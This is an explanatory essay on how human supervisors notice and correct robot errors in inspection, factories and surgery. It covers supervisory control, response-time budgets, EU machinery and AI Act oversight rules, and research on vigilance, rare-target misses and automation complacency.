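# How people notice and correct robot errors in inspection, manufacturing and healthcare

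## What does it mean to notice a robot's error and intervene?

Robots inspect bridges, storage tanks and power plants, assemble products in factories, and hold the instruments in many surgical operations. In each of these fields, a person usually remains responsible for the work, which includes noticing when the robot goes wrong and intervening in time. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan traces this subject to the 1960s, when laboratory experiments and an early lunar probe showed how hard it is to control a machine from a distance.

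The work and the possible errors differ by field. An inspector sends a crawler, a small tracked vehicle with a camera, along the inside of a tank, or flies a drone along the underside of a bridge, and checks the pictures for cracks and rust. The crawler may miss a crack. In a factory, a robot arm inside a fenced cell repeatedly takes parts from a tray and fastens them together, while a worker looks after several such cells. The arm may grip a part at the wrong angle. A surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the patient and moves two hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy those movements inside the body. An instrument may stop following the surgeon's hand.

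A robot error is any action or output that departs from what the task requires, whether or not a part has broken. Engineers often make finer distinctions. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, uses "failure" for the wrong behaviour, "error" for the internal state that led to it, and "fault" for whatever caused that state. In its example, poor lighting (the fault) disrupts a robot's face recognition (the error), and the robot then fails at its task. The wider meaning of "error" is more useful here because a worker beside a factory cell sees only the wrong behaviour and has to act on it, often long before anyone knows the cause.

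Noticing an error means becoming aware that it is happening or has happened, before knowing why. A person intervenes when they change what the robot does by stopping it, correcting it, taking over from it or overruling its result.

### The chain from error to recovery

Several steps lie between a robot's error and a good outcome, and each depends on the one before it:

error → cue → noticing → understanding → decision → action → safe state → recovery

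A cue is anything a person could perceive that reveals the error, such as a jerk, a noise or a wrong number on a screen. A safe state is one in which the robot no longer adds danger. Recovery means returning the work to its planned course.

A test of a bolting robot shows the steps from noticing an error to correcting it. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm with a camera and a motor-driven socket that tightens the clamp joining two pipes. The operator watches the camera picture, a moving 3D model of the arm and live plots of force and torque on a screen. In one test, the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was more than four centimetres out. The operator could check the position before the arm moved, but deliberately let the error pass as part of the test. While the arm was moving, the operator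 saw the mistake in the camera picture, stopped the arm and took manual control. The operator then guided the socket onto the bolt with a hand-held stylus that transmits the contact forces to the hand. The control software is designed to bring the arm to a safe state before any such change of control.

The researchers planned both the wrong position and the operator's initial oversight. Their test therefore shows that the chain can be completed with this equipment, but it doesn't measure how often an operator would catch such an error in ordinary work.

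The same job shows why an operator might miss an error. There may be no cue, because some problems, such as data that go missing inside the software, produce no obvious symptom, as Honig and Oron-Gilad point out. Even when the camera picture shows the socket drifting, the operator may be looking at the torque plot. People also have a limited ability to pay attention to a machine that nearly always works.

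An operator who sees the arm move oddly may take it for a planned detour. In *Helping or watching it happen*, Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026) filmed 17 people playing noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot that sometimes stalled or dropped a ball. They note that players often find it hard to tell an error from intended behaviour, and may be unsure whose job it is to step in.

Someone who understands the problem can still intervene too early or too late. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices intervened early, while people with more experience waited until the robot met an obstacle. The scenario made a larger difference than experience did. Neither approach is always right, because intervening early interrupts work that might have turned out fine, and waiting takes time.

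The intervention itself can also fail. Fabian and von Stryk (2025), in *Hector UI*, describe a control screen for rescue and inspection robots that includes an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand to avert danger. The on-screen button sends its command over an ordinary network connection, and they warn that nobody should rely on it in a critical situation. Their robots also have physical stop buttons that work independently of that software. Even a stop that works may not make the robot safe, since a drone falls when its motors are cut.

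People tend to forget the recovery step. Pagliara and colleagues also simulated a broken socket motor and had one experienced operator tighten the bolt by remote control 20 times. Nineteen attempts succeeded. In the other, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, although the screen showed the arm's full posture. The intervention had caused a new error, which also had to be noticed before anyone could correct it.

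Honig and Oron-Gilad arrange the middle of this chain in much the same way, adapting an older model of how people process warnings. In their model, a blockage at any stage can hold up the stages after it. Most of the experiments they reviewed took place indoors with one person and a robot, very often a small humanoid called NAO, and few looked at unplanned failures. The sequence is a sensible way to look for weak points, but it is not based on measurements of how factory workers or surgeons behave.

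### Three roles for the person

How the chain runs depends on what the person is doing when the error occurs.

A person may direct a robot's every movement, which is called teleoperation when the robot is at a distance. The surgeon at the console works this way, and so does a pilot who steers an inspection drone by hand. They can intervene without a handover, because they correct the robot by moving their hands differently. The difficulty is perceiving the remote site. Sheridan observes that operators easily lose track of where a remote arm is and how fast it is moving, since they usually watch it on video without peripheral vision or a good sense of depth.

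A person may instead approve each step. Pagliara and colleagues divide bolting into six steps, from the approach to the final retreat, and after each one the robot waits until the operator accepts the result or orders a repeat. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes two approval rules: the user must agree before the robot acts, or the robot announces what it is doing and continues unless the user objects. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies a ten-point scale of automation to farm robots, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto an action before the robot goes ahead. The choice of rule matters when the person is distracted, because a robot that requires approval will wait, while one that acts unless the person objects will carry out any error.

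Finally, a person, called the supervisor, may watch a robot that acts alone. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), for example, an arm inserts a gear while a person watches. When the gear sticks, the person takes control, frees the gear and hands control back. When control passes from robot to person during a task, it is called a takeover. A takeover is harder than a correction by a pilot who was steering all along, because the supervisor has to work out what the robot was doing before correcting it.

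Which of these roles a person has depends more on the moment than on the robot. The bolting operator approves a position, watches the arm move and then steers it, all within one job. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes a related argument about medical robots, whose users range from clinicians in direct control to clinicians who only oversee. A single label for a robot's autonomy can hide who approves a risky action and who can override it.

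### Sheridan's account of supervisory control

Most writing on the watching role goes back to Sheridan's idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine carries out the steps. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by comparing the arrangement to an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. With a robot, a computer does the staff's part. It senses the surroundings, acts on them and adjusts its own actions, and the person gives instructions only now and then.

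They divide the supervisor's work into five functions:

1. Planning: deciding what the machine should do, and when it should stop.
2. Instructing: putting the plan into the computer.
3. Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues.
4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learning: using the experience to plan better.

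The functions feed back into one another at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring happen almost at once. An intervention often leads to new instructions, which takes longer, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. A factory worker who clears a jammed part has intervened. If the worker later changes the tray so that parts stop jamming, the lesson has also reached the plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies this scheme to programmers who supervise AI coding agents.

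Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. Hardly anything can go wrong, because the operator can see both the doors and the passenger. In a larger system, they argue, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once and might be unable to weigh all the information even if it were available. They wanted systems to alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and to show only what each decision requires. They also recognized that supervisors act on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who trusts it too little keeps checking details and may be quicker doing the job alone.

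### The time condition

A person can prevent harm only if the whole response fits into the time available. In symbols:

N + D + A + S < B

N is the time the person takes to notice the error, D the time to understand it and decide what to do, A the time to carry out the action, and S the time the robot then needs to stop or reach another safe state. B, the time budget, runs from the first sign of the error to the harm it would cause.

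Suppose a robot arm moves at 10 centimetres a second and the camera first shows it to be off course 40 centimetres before it would strike a pipe. The operator has four seconds to stop it. If the operator needs two seconds to notice the error, one to decide and half a second to press the button, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to halt, the total is 3.7 seconds and the arm stops in time. At twice the speed, the same operator has only two seconds and fails to prevent the collision. Transmission delay can also make the intervention too late. If the picture arrives 0.2 seconds late and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the arm, the total at the original speed rises to 4.1 seconds. Fabian and von Stryk therefore display the delay on each camera picture so the operator can judge how old the view is.

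The condition must hold for slow responses as well as average ones, and clinical work leaves little time for delay. *RFM-HRI* (2026), which introduces a dataset on failures of a medical robot, describes time pressure and the demands of team coordination as factors that can worsen the consequences of a failure.

When a person cannot react fast enough, the machine has to react by itself. Sheridan recalls that early remote arms had to react faster than a distant operator could to avoid collisions and dropped objects, and that supervisory control helped by leaving those reactions to a computer at the site. A modern equivalent is the bolting robot's control software, which lets the arm give way on contact. Pagliara and colleagues pushed a misaligned socket against the bolt 20 times with this software and 20 times with a rigid controller. With the rigid controller, peak force was about 163 newtons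 and the arm went into a safety stop every time. The software reduced peak force to about 50 newtons and avoided any safety stops.

### Errors of movement and errors of result

The errors discussed so far have mostly been errors of movement, such as an arm going to the wrong place, gripping badly or stalling. Someone watching may notice them. An error of result is a fault in what the robot delivers. For example, a crawler may drive a faultless route but produce a report that leaves out a crack. Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge that the bolting robot can also make such errors, since a step may pass its torque and appearance checks while the joint would fail some other acceptance test.

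In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024), people placed six workshop objects on a shelf, and a humanoid robot scanned the shelf and told or showed them what it had found. The robot missed 63 of the 726 objects that were not completely hidden, or nearly 9 per cent. It gave no warning, because its software did not register that an object was absent. The participants could check the robot's list against the shelf in front of them, but an engineer reading a crack report in an office needs the original images or a second inspection to find out what is missing.

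This also changes the time condition. The time available for intervening is counted from the first sign of the error. A crack may take months to become dangerous, but if the first sign is the damage itself, no time is left to intervene.

Checking can go wrong through a miss or a false alarm. A miss is an error that no person or system flags. The crack that the crawler left out becomes a miss if the engineer overlooks it too. A false alarm is a flag without an error, as when a worker stops an arm that had only paused as planned. Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms, because a person who steps in at the slightest doubt also stops more robots that were working properly.

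People may also doubt a robot more readily after some kinds of error than others. In the online video experiment reported in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), physical slips lowered viewers' opinion of a robot's reliability the most, followed by freezes. Mistakes that viewers could attribute to faulty object recognition or planning lowered it the least. The experiment measured opinions, not whether viewers caught the errors, but it gives some reason for concern about inspection, where people may still consider a robot reliable if it moves smoothly but recognises objects poorly.

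## Why do laws and safety standards require that people can step in?

People can miss a robot's errors or misjudge how reliable it is, yet laws and safety standards still require that someone can intervene. In a factory, that person is the last resort after fences and sensors, whereas a surgical robot depends on the surgeon continuously. The European Union has also created a general duty of human oversight for some AI systems.

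### The reasons for keeping a person involved

Designers cannot list every failure in advance. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to identify a machine's hazards before they sell it, including hazards from misuse they can reasonably foresee. If the machine's behaviour will change as it learns, they must also consider the changes they can foresee at that point. A person can respond to problems that this process misses and nobody wrote a rule for, such as oil dripping onto a sensor.

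A person can correct a failure that the designers overlooked only if it produces a cue and leaves enough time to act. The person also has no training for such a failure, and even the experienced operator in Pagliara and colleagues' bolting test caused a new error after taking over. It makes sense to give people a way to intervene, but less sense to rely on them to catch whatever the designers missed.

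A person may also have information that the robot lacks. A surgeon may remember that an earlier operation left scar tissue that the planning software doesn't account for, and a factory worker may have heard that the supplier changed the trays this morning. This advantage shrinks as the person gets farther from the work. Someone watching six crawlers on a screen may know less about each tank than the crawlers' sensors record, and a person who misunderstands the situation can overrule a correct result.

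Finally, someone must answer for the outcome, and a robot cannot pay compensation or lose a medical licence. But holding people responsible doesn't give them the means to prevent harm, and an investigator could blame a supervisor who had only half a second to act. Responsibility also need not fall on the person watching the robot. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to assess risks and design a safe machine. If the machine's behaviour evolves, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the safety software's decisions. These data remain available for a year so that authorities can check whether the machine complied with the law.

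Public concern gives legislators a further reason to act. Robotics4EU, an EU-funded project, surveyed policymakers, roboticists and members of the public in 15 countries online and received 1,232 responses. CORDIS, the EU's service for publishing research results, reports that safety was the top ethical concern. But the project sorted concerns into five groups, so safety may not have ranked above unemployment or surveillance, which came top in other groups. In a separate consultation of 742 citizens in November 2021, the vast majority wanted robots limited and regulated, and healthcare robots were among their largest worries. Neither result, as CORDIS reports it, shows whether a human supervisor would reassure people.

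### Why an emergency stop cannot replace a guard

ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machines, ranks protective measures. The designer first removes the hazard or reduces it, for example by making a robot arm lighter or slower. The designer then adds guards and protective devices, such as fences and light curtains, to deal with the risks that remain. A light curtain stops the arm when someone breaks one of its beams. Warnings and training come last. ISO 12100 classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, and ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, does not allow it to replace safeguards.

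European Union machinery law requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". They must work in every operating mode and stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if having one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

With a light curtain, the response time depends on how fast a sensor reacts instead of how long a person takes to notice, decide and act.

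Suppose a robot makes 100 dangerous movements over its working life. Sensors stop 95 of them, and a person watching stops 40 per cent of the rest, so three cause harm. If the factory removes the sensors because someone is watching anyway, and that person still stops 40 per cent, 60 cause harm. Even with the sensors, more than three may cause harm, since an error that gets past the sensors may also be hard for a person to see.

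Factory standards avoid making safety depend on a person watching the robot, and this includes ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to make sure that foreseeable human errors don't create hazards, and to avoid designs that require whoever monitors the machine to concentrate for long periods. So a worker who looks after several robot cells is there mainly to keep production going.

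These measures protect people from the arm but do little for the product. A fence, for example, does not prevent the arm from fastening every part at the wrong angle.

### Why medical rules rely on the clinician

A fence cannot separate a surgical robot from the patient, because its instruments work inside the body, and stopping the robot can also be dangerous. IEC 80601-2-77, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, therefore covers both basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety concerns physical hazards such as electric shock, while essential performance concerns clinical functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. For example, if an arm stops while its instrument is holding a bleeding vessel, someone with clinical skill has to decide what to do next.

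The same organisation's technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on medical equipment that does some of its work autonomously. It separates four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. For example, a surgeon might select a cut that the robot then makes by itself. For each function, the manufacturer can consider what the clinician still has to do and what information they need to do it.

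The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says robotically assisted surgical devices cannot perform surgery without direct human control. The agency reviews the devices but does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it leaves training to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals. The hospital therefore largely determines whether a surgeon has practised what to do when a robotic arm fails.

Relying on the surgeon is reasonable while the surgeon moves the instruments and can correct them directly. It becomes less reasonable as the robot does more by itself, because the surgeon then supervises, and supervisors have difficulty noticing errors and taking over.

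### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a robot is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and if product law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The act does not cover surgical robots that contain no AI.

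Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, whose text was consolidated on 27 July 2026, the company that supplies the system (the provider) must design it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

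The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a stop control. It can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system, for example a hospital), such as keeping a second trained clinician in the room.

The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Suppose AI software plans and guides a robot's cuts for a knee implant.

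1. The surgeon must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If it works poorly on knees with earlier implants, the surgeon needs to know.
2. The surgeon must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
3. The surgeon must be able to interpret the output correctly. A confidence score of 90 per cent is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it measures.
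4. The surgeon must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Since nobody can reverse a cut in bone, the chance to reject it has to come first.
5. The surgeon must be able to intervene or interrupt the system, using a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for robots.

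The five duties cover most of the steps from noticing an error to reaching a safe state, but they concern what the provider makes possible. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, though. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum response time, so a hospital could meet all these requirements without knowing how often its surgeons would catch a wrong cut.

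### What a remote supervisor must be able to do

The Machinery Regulation has more specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without constant interaction with an operator. They take effect on 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces an older directive. These rules could cover a robot that carries parts around a factory or a crawler that inspects a tank by itself. Some inspection robots will fall outside them, because the regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety, and leaves drones to aviation law where that law covers the same safety requirements.

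The European Union uses the term "supervisory function" for the remote link between such a machine and its supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch the machine constantly through this link, and so may attend to other things. Where a machine needs the link, Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires the link to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether it is safely positioned. The link must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires intervention.

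The supervisor may use the link only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are operational. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

A supervisor can't take full control through this link because it accepts only a few commands. Steering a stuck crawler free would presumably require a separate remote-control mode. Remote-controlled machines have their own requirements, including an automatic stop if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

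Alerts for unforeseen situations are also hard to provide, because the machine has to detect something its designers did not plan for. Sometimes it can do so indirectly, for example by detecting that a crawler's tracks are turning while its position stays the same. But an overlooked crack may leave no such trace, in which case the supervisor receives no alert.

Read literally, the requirement that the supervisor can see the machine also applies to the stop command, so a supervisor whose camera picture fails could lose the remote stop at the same moment. Even then, the machine must remain safe. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it carries out the supervisor's orders, and a lost network connection must not create a hazard. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles near it, or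 both.

The remote supervisor therefore supplements the machine's own protection, as the emergency stop does in a factory. Section 3.2.4 does not limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a required response time.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these two laws fit together. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

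Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, the requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14, apply directly alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, very little of the AI Act applies directly, so the corresponding requirements have to be added to the product law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

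| | Machinery | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | B, previously A | A |
| Source of the AI requirements | Machinery Regulation, after the Commission amends it | AI Act, alongside medical device law |
| Date | New requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply from 2 August 2028 |
| What the Commission must still adopt | Acts that add AI requirements to Annex III | Acts, due by 2 August 2027, that specify where device law allows it to limit AI Act requirements |

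For machinery, the Commission has to write delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Parliament and the Council have at least two months to object, so the Commission needs to finish well before August 2028.

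Machines sold from January 2027 must already meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including Section 3.2.4. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, cautions that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

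The rules for medical devices are simpler for now. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices before sale, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. The August 2028 date is a year later than originally planned. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals may therefore continue to buy surgical robots that nobody has assessed against Article 14.

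The Commission could also limit some of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices, including those in Article 14. It may do this only where device law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. By 1 August 2027, it must publish guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product laws together.

A separate reform may change the law again. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the Commission's December 2025 proposal for medical devices would make device law the primary framework for AI in these products. In response, members of the European Parliament's public health committee support removing duplicate requirements and want the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices, according to a Romanian news report, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. They also want health institutions to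 have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

### The argument over the change

Supporters of the change mainly wanted to avoid duplication. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Before the change, its manufacturer might have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. A single assessment saves work and reduces the chance that two authorities will interpret similar requirements differently.

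The medical device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), made the same case for its own products. It argued that putting AI requirements into device law would avoid overlapping obligations while maintaining high standards. Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws to Section B (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but the final text moved only machinery. According to MedTech Europe, medical devices were not moved because the Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements.

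The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German occupational safety body. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the June vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, had urged legislators to reject the deal. In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi argues that machinery law may deal with physical safety but was not designed for the full range of harms from AI. Software in a machine can also affect a worker's pace, tasks, autonomy and ability to challenge decisions. EDRi fears these effects will be harder to address if companies describe the software as optimisation or quality control. It also objects to the delay, which leaves people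 without the promised safeguards for longer.

The change may make little difference for a robot arm that moves wrongly, provided the delegated acts reproduce the substance of Article 14. EDRi's objection is stronger for fundamental rights, because Article 14 covers them but the Commission's task is to add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, and its preamble excludes software intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency. Some software that manages workers may still count as high-risk, however, because employment is on the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

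### Can oversight rules make a flawed system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, makes a more basic objection to rules of this kind, which is that people cannot reliably provide the required oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that people often accept wrong advice from the algorithms and overrule good advice.

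Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can shift responsibility to that person. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

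The same could happen with robots. A hospital might accept a bone-cutting robot with known planning errors because the surgeon can override it. If surgeons rarely recognise a bad plan in time, the override makes the purchase easier to defend but does little to protect patients.

The best reply to Green is that a person can be useful as an extra protection even if they would be a poor one on their own. In the example of the 100 dangerous movements, the watcher stops two of the five that the sensors miss. Robots also differ from the algorithms Green studied, because people can often see a wrong movement and can sometimes prevent harm by stopping the robot. Machinery law avoids much of his criticism by requiring the machine to protect people without the supervisor's help.

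That reply is weaker for surgical plans and inspection reports, where no fence or light curtain can catch the error and safety may depend on a person's judgement. Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable there. A manufacturer that relies on people to catch a robot's errors should have to show how often they succeed.

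## How good are people at noticing that automation has gone wrong?

People notice automation errors fairly well when the errors are common and watching is their only task. They do much worse when errors are rare and they have other work to do, which are the conditions a good robot creates. Most of the experiments behind these findings used simulated cockpits, control rooms and search tasks on a computer screen, and only a few involved robots.

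In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make a person's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person. That person then has to monitor the machine, which is exhausting, and no longer practises the skills they will need when it fails. A worker who tightens bolts by hand all day knows how a crossed thread feels, but may lose that feel after five years of watching a robot do it, and still has to help with the bolts that go wrong. Bainbridge called such contradictions the ironies of automation, and one of them is that operators need more training after their machines are automated than they did before.

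Bainbridge presented an argument without measurements. Experiments have examined four ways human monitoring can fail: people's attention declines over long periods of watching, they miss rare events, they check a machine less when it runs steadily, and they lose track of a situation when they are not acting in it.

### Attention declines during long watching

People who watch for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as time goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have observed it in people who look for intrusions into computer networks, operate partly automated trains or monitor industrial processes. Such work demands continuous attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Someone who supervises a tank crawler for three hours may therefore be less likely to spot a slipping track in the third hour than in the first, even if the slip looks the same.

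This gives some support to the Machinery Regulation's rule against designs that demand long periods of concentration. But short shifts do not fully solve the problem, because people can also miss errors in the first few minutes.

### People miss rare events more often

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the displays did. They answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare, which suggests they gave up sooner.

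About 0.5 per cent of mammograms show cancer, but one particular sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied how well people find such rare targets, using millions of searches by people playing a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. They spotted 27 per cent of those very rare items, but 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Players also had less practice with the rare items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. A robot's supervisor likewise gets less practice at spotting unusual errors.

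Signal detection theory shows how people can miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if their eyesight is no worse. Suppose a worker watches a robot arm place parts, judges how odd each movement looks, and stops the robot whenever the oddness exceeds a chosen threshold. Normal movements have an average oddness of 0 and faulty ones an average of 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some normal movements look odder than some faulty ones.

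| Threshold | Faulty movements the worker stops (hits) | Normal movements the worker stops (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

The worker sees equally well in both rows, since the averages remain two standard deviations apart. Only the threshold has changed.

Now suppose that 50 of every 1,000 movements are faulty. With a threshold of 1, the worker misses 8 of the 50 errors and stops 151 normal movements, which makes 159 wrong decisions. With a threshold of 2.5, the worker misses 35 errors but stops only 6 normal movements, which makes 41 wrong decisions. A worker who wants to be right as often as possible, or whose manager complains about every needless stop, will move towards the higher threshold.

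If p is the share of movements that are faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest wrong decisions in this example is

1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

Suppose a worker judges each robot movement by how abnormal it looks. Faulty movements score two standard deviations higher on average than good ones, and the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. If half of the movements are faulty, the worker makes the fewest mistakes, counting both missed faults and false alarms, by reporting any movement that scores more than 1 standard deviation above the average good one. This threshold rises to about 2.5 if 5 per cent of movements are faulty, and to 4.45 if one in 1,000 is. At a threshold of 4.45, the worker catches fewer than 1 per cent of the errors.

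That calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true of robots. If a miss is about 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the best threshold at a 5 per cent error rate returns to roughly 1, and the worker should accept 151 needless stops to catch 42 errors. Few people would find it easy to keep stopping the robot that often, and doing so only makes sense if the factory accepts the lost production.

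The model explains only part of what Wolfe and colleagues found. It describes how people judge what they have seen, but people who stop searching early may never look at the target. Some misses may also come from haste, and searchers can catch these when they get a chance to correct their last answer. That chance is very useful to an engineer reviewing pictures of a tank, but it does not help someone watching a robot arm that is about to hit a pipe.

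### People check steady machines less

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

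For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with the variable rate. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

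The poor detection therefore depended on having other work to do. Fatigue from watching cannot alone explain it, because people who only watched did well. A factory worker who looks after several robot cells is closer to the participants who had to fly and manage fuel at the same time. An inspector with a long list of parts is too, and may look less closely at parts a robot has already checked.

Experience offers limited protection against missing automation failures. In a realistic air traffic simulation, experienced controllers used a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they worked without it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice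 does not overcome it. The review reaches a similar conclusion about automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals, so a second person in the control room may add less protection than a manager expects.

### Is complacency a mistake or a sensible use of attention?

A worker can miss most of a robot's errors without being careless or complacent, because a person with several tasks cannot check everything. Suppose that checking one joint takes 10 cents' worth of a worker's time and that a bad joint costs €100 to fix if the worker misses it. If the robot spoils one joint in 500, each check saves 20 cents on average and is worth making. If it spoils one in 5,000, each check saves only 2 cents, and the worker does better to spend the time elsewhere, even though they will then miss nearly every bad joint.

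Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error could cause. If a bad joint could cause €1 million of damage, each check saves an average of €200, even if only one joint in 5,000 is bad.

To show that people were complacent, an experimenter has to show that they missed errors and also work out how often a sensible person would have checked. The results of Parasuraman and colleagues can be used to argue that people were complacent or that they were sensible. People detected failures well when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that they were dividing their attention when they were busy. But some of the people whose automation performed at a constant level had automation that was always poor, so they had good reason to keep checking. If they too relaxed because its performance was steady, that is harder to defend as sensible.

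A sensible person can also misjudge a robot's error rate. A robot that spoils one joint in 500 has a 14 per cent chance of producing 1,000 good joints in a row, and a worker who has watched such a run could reasonably believe that the robot is much better than it is. The worker can correct this belief only with information from outside their own experience, such as the factory's records of defects.

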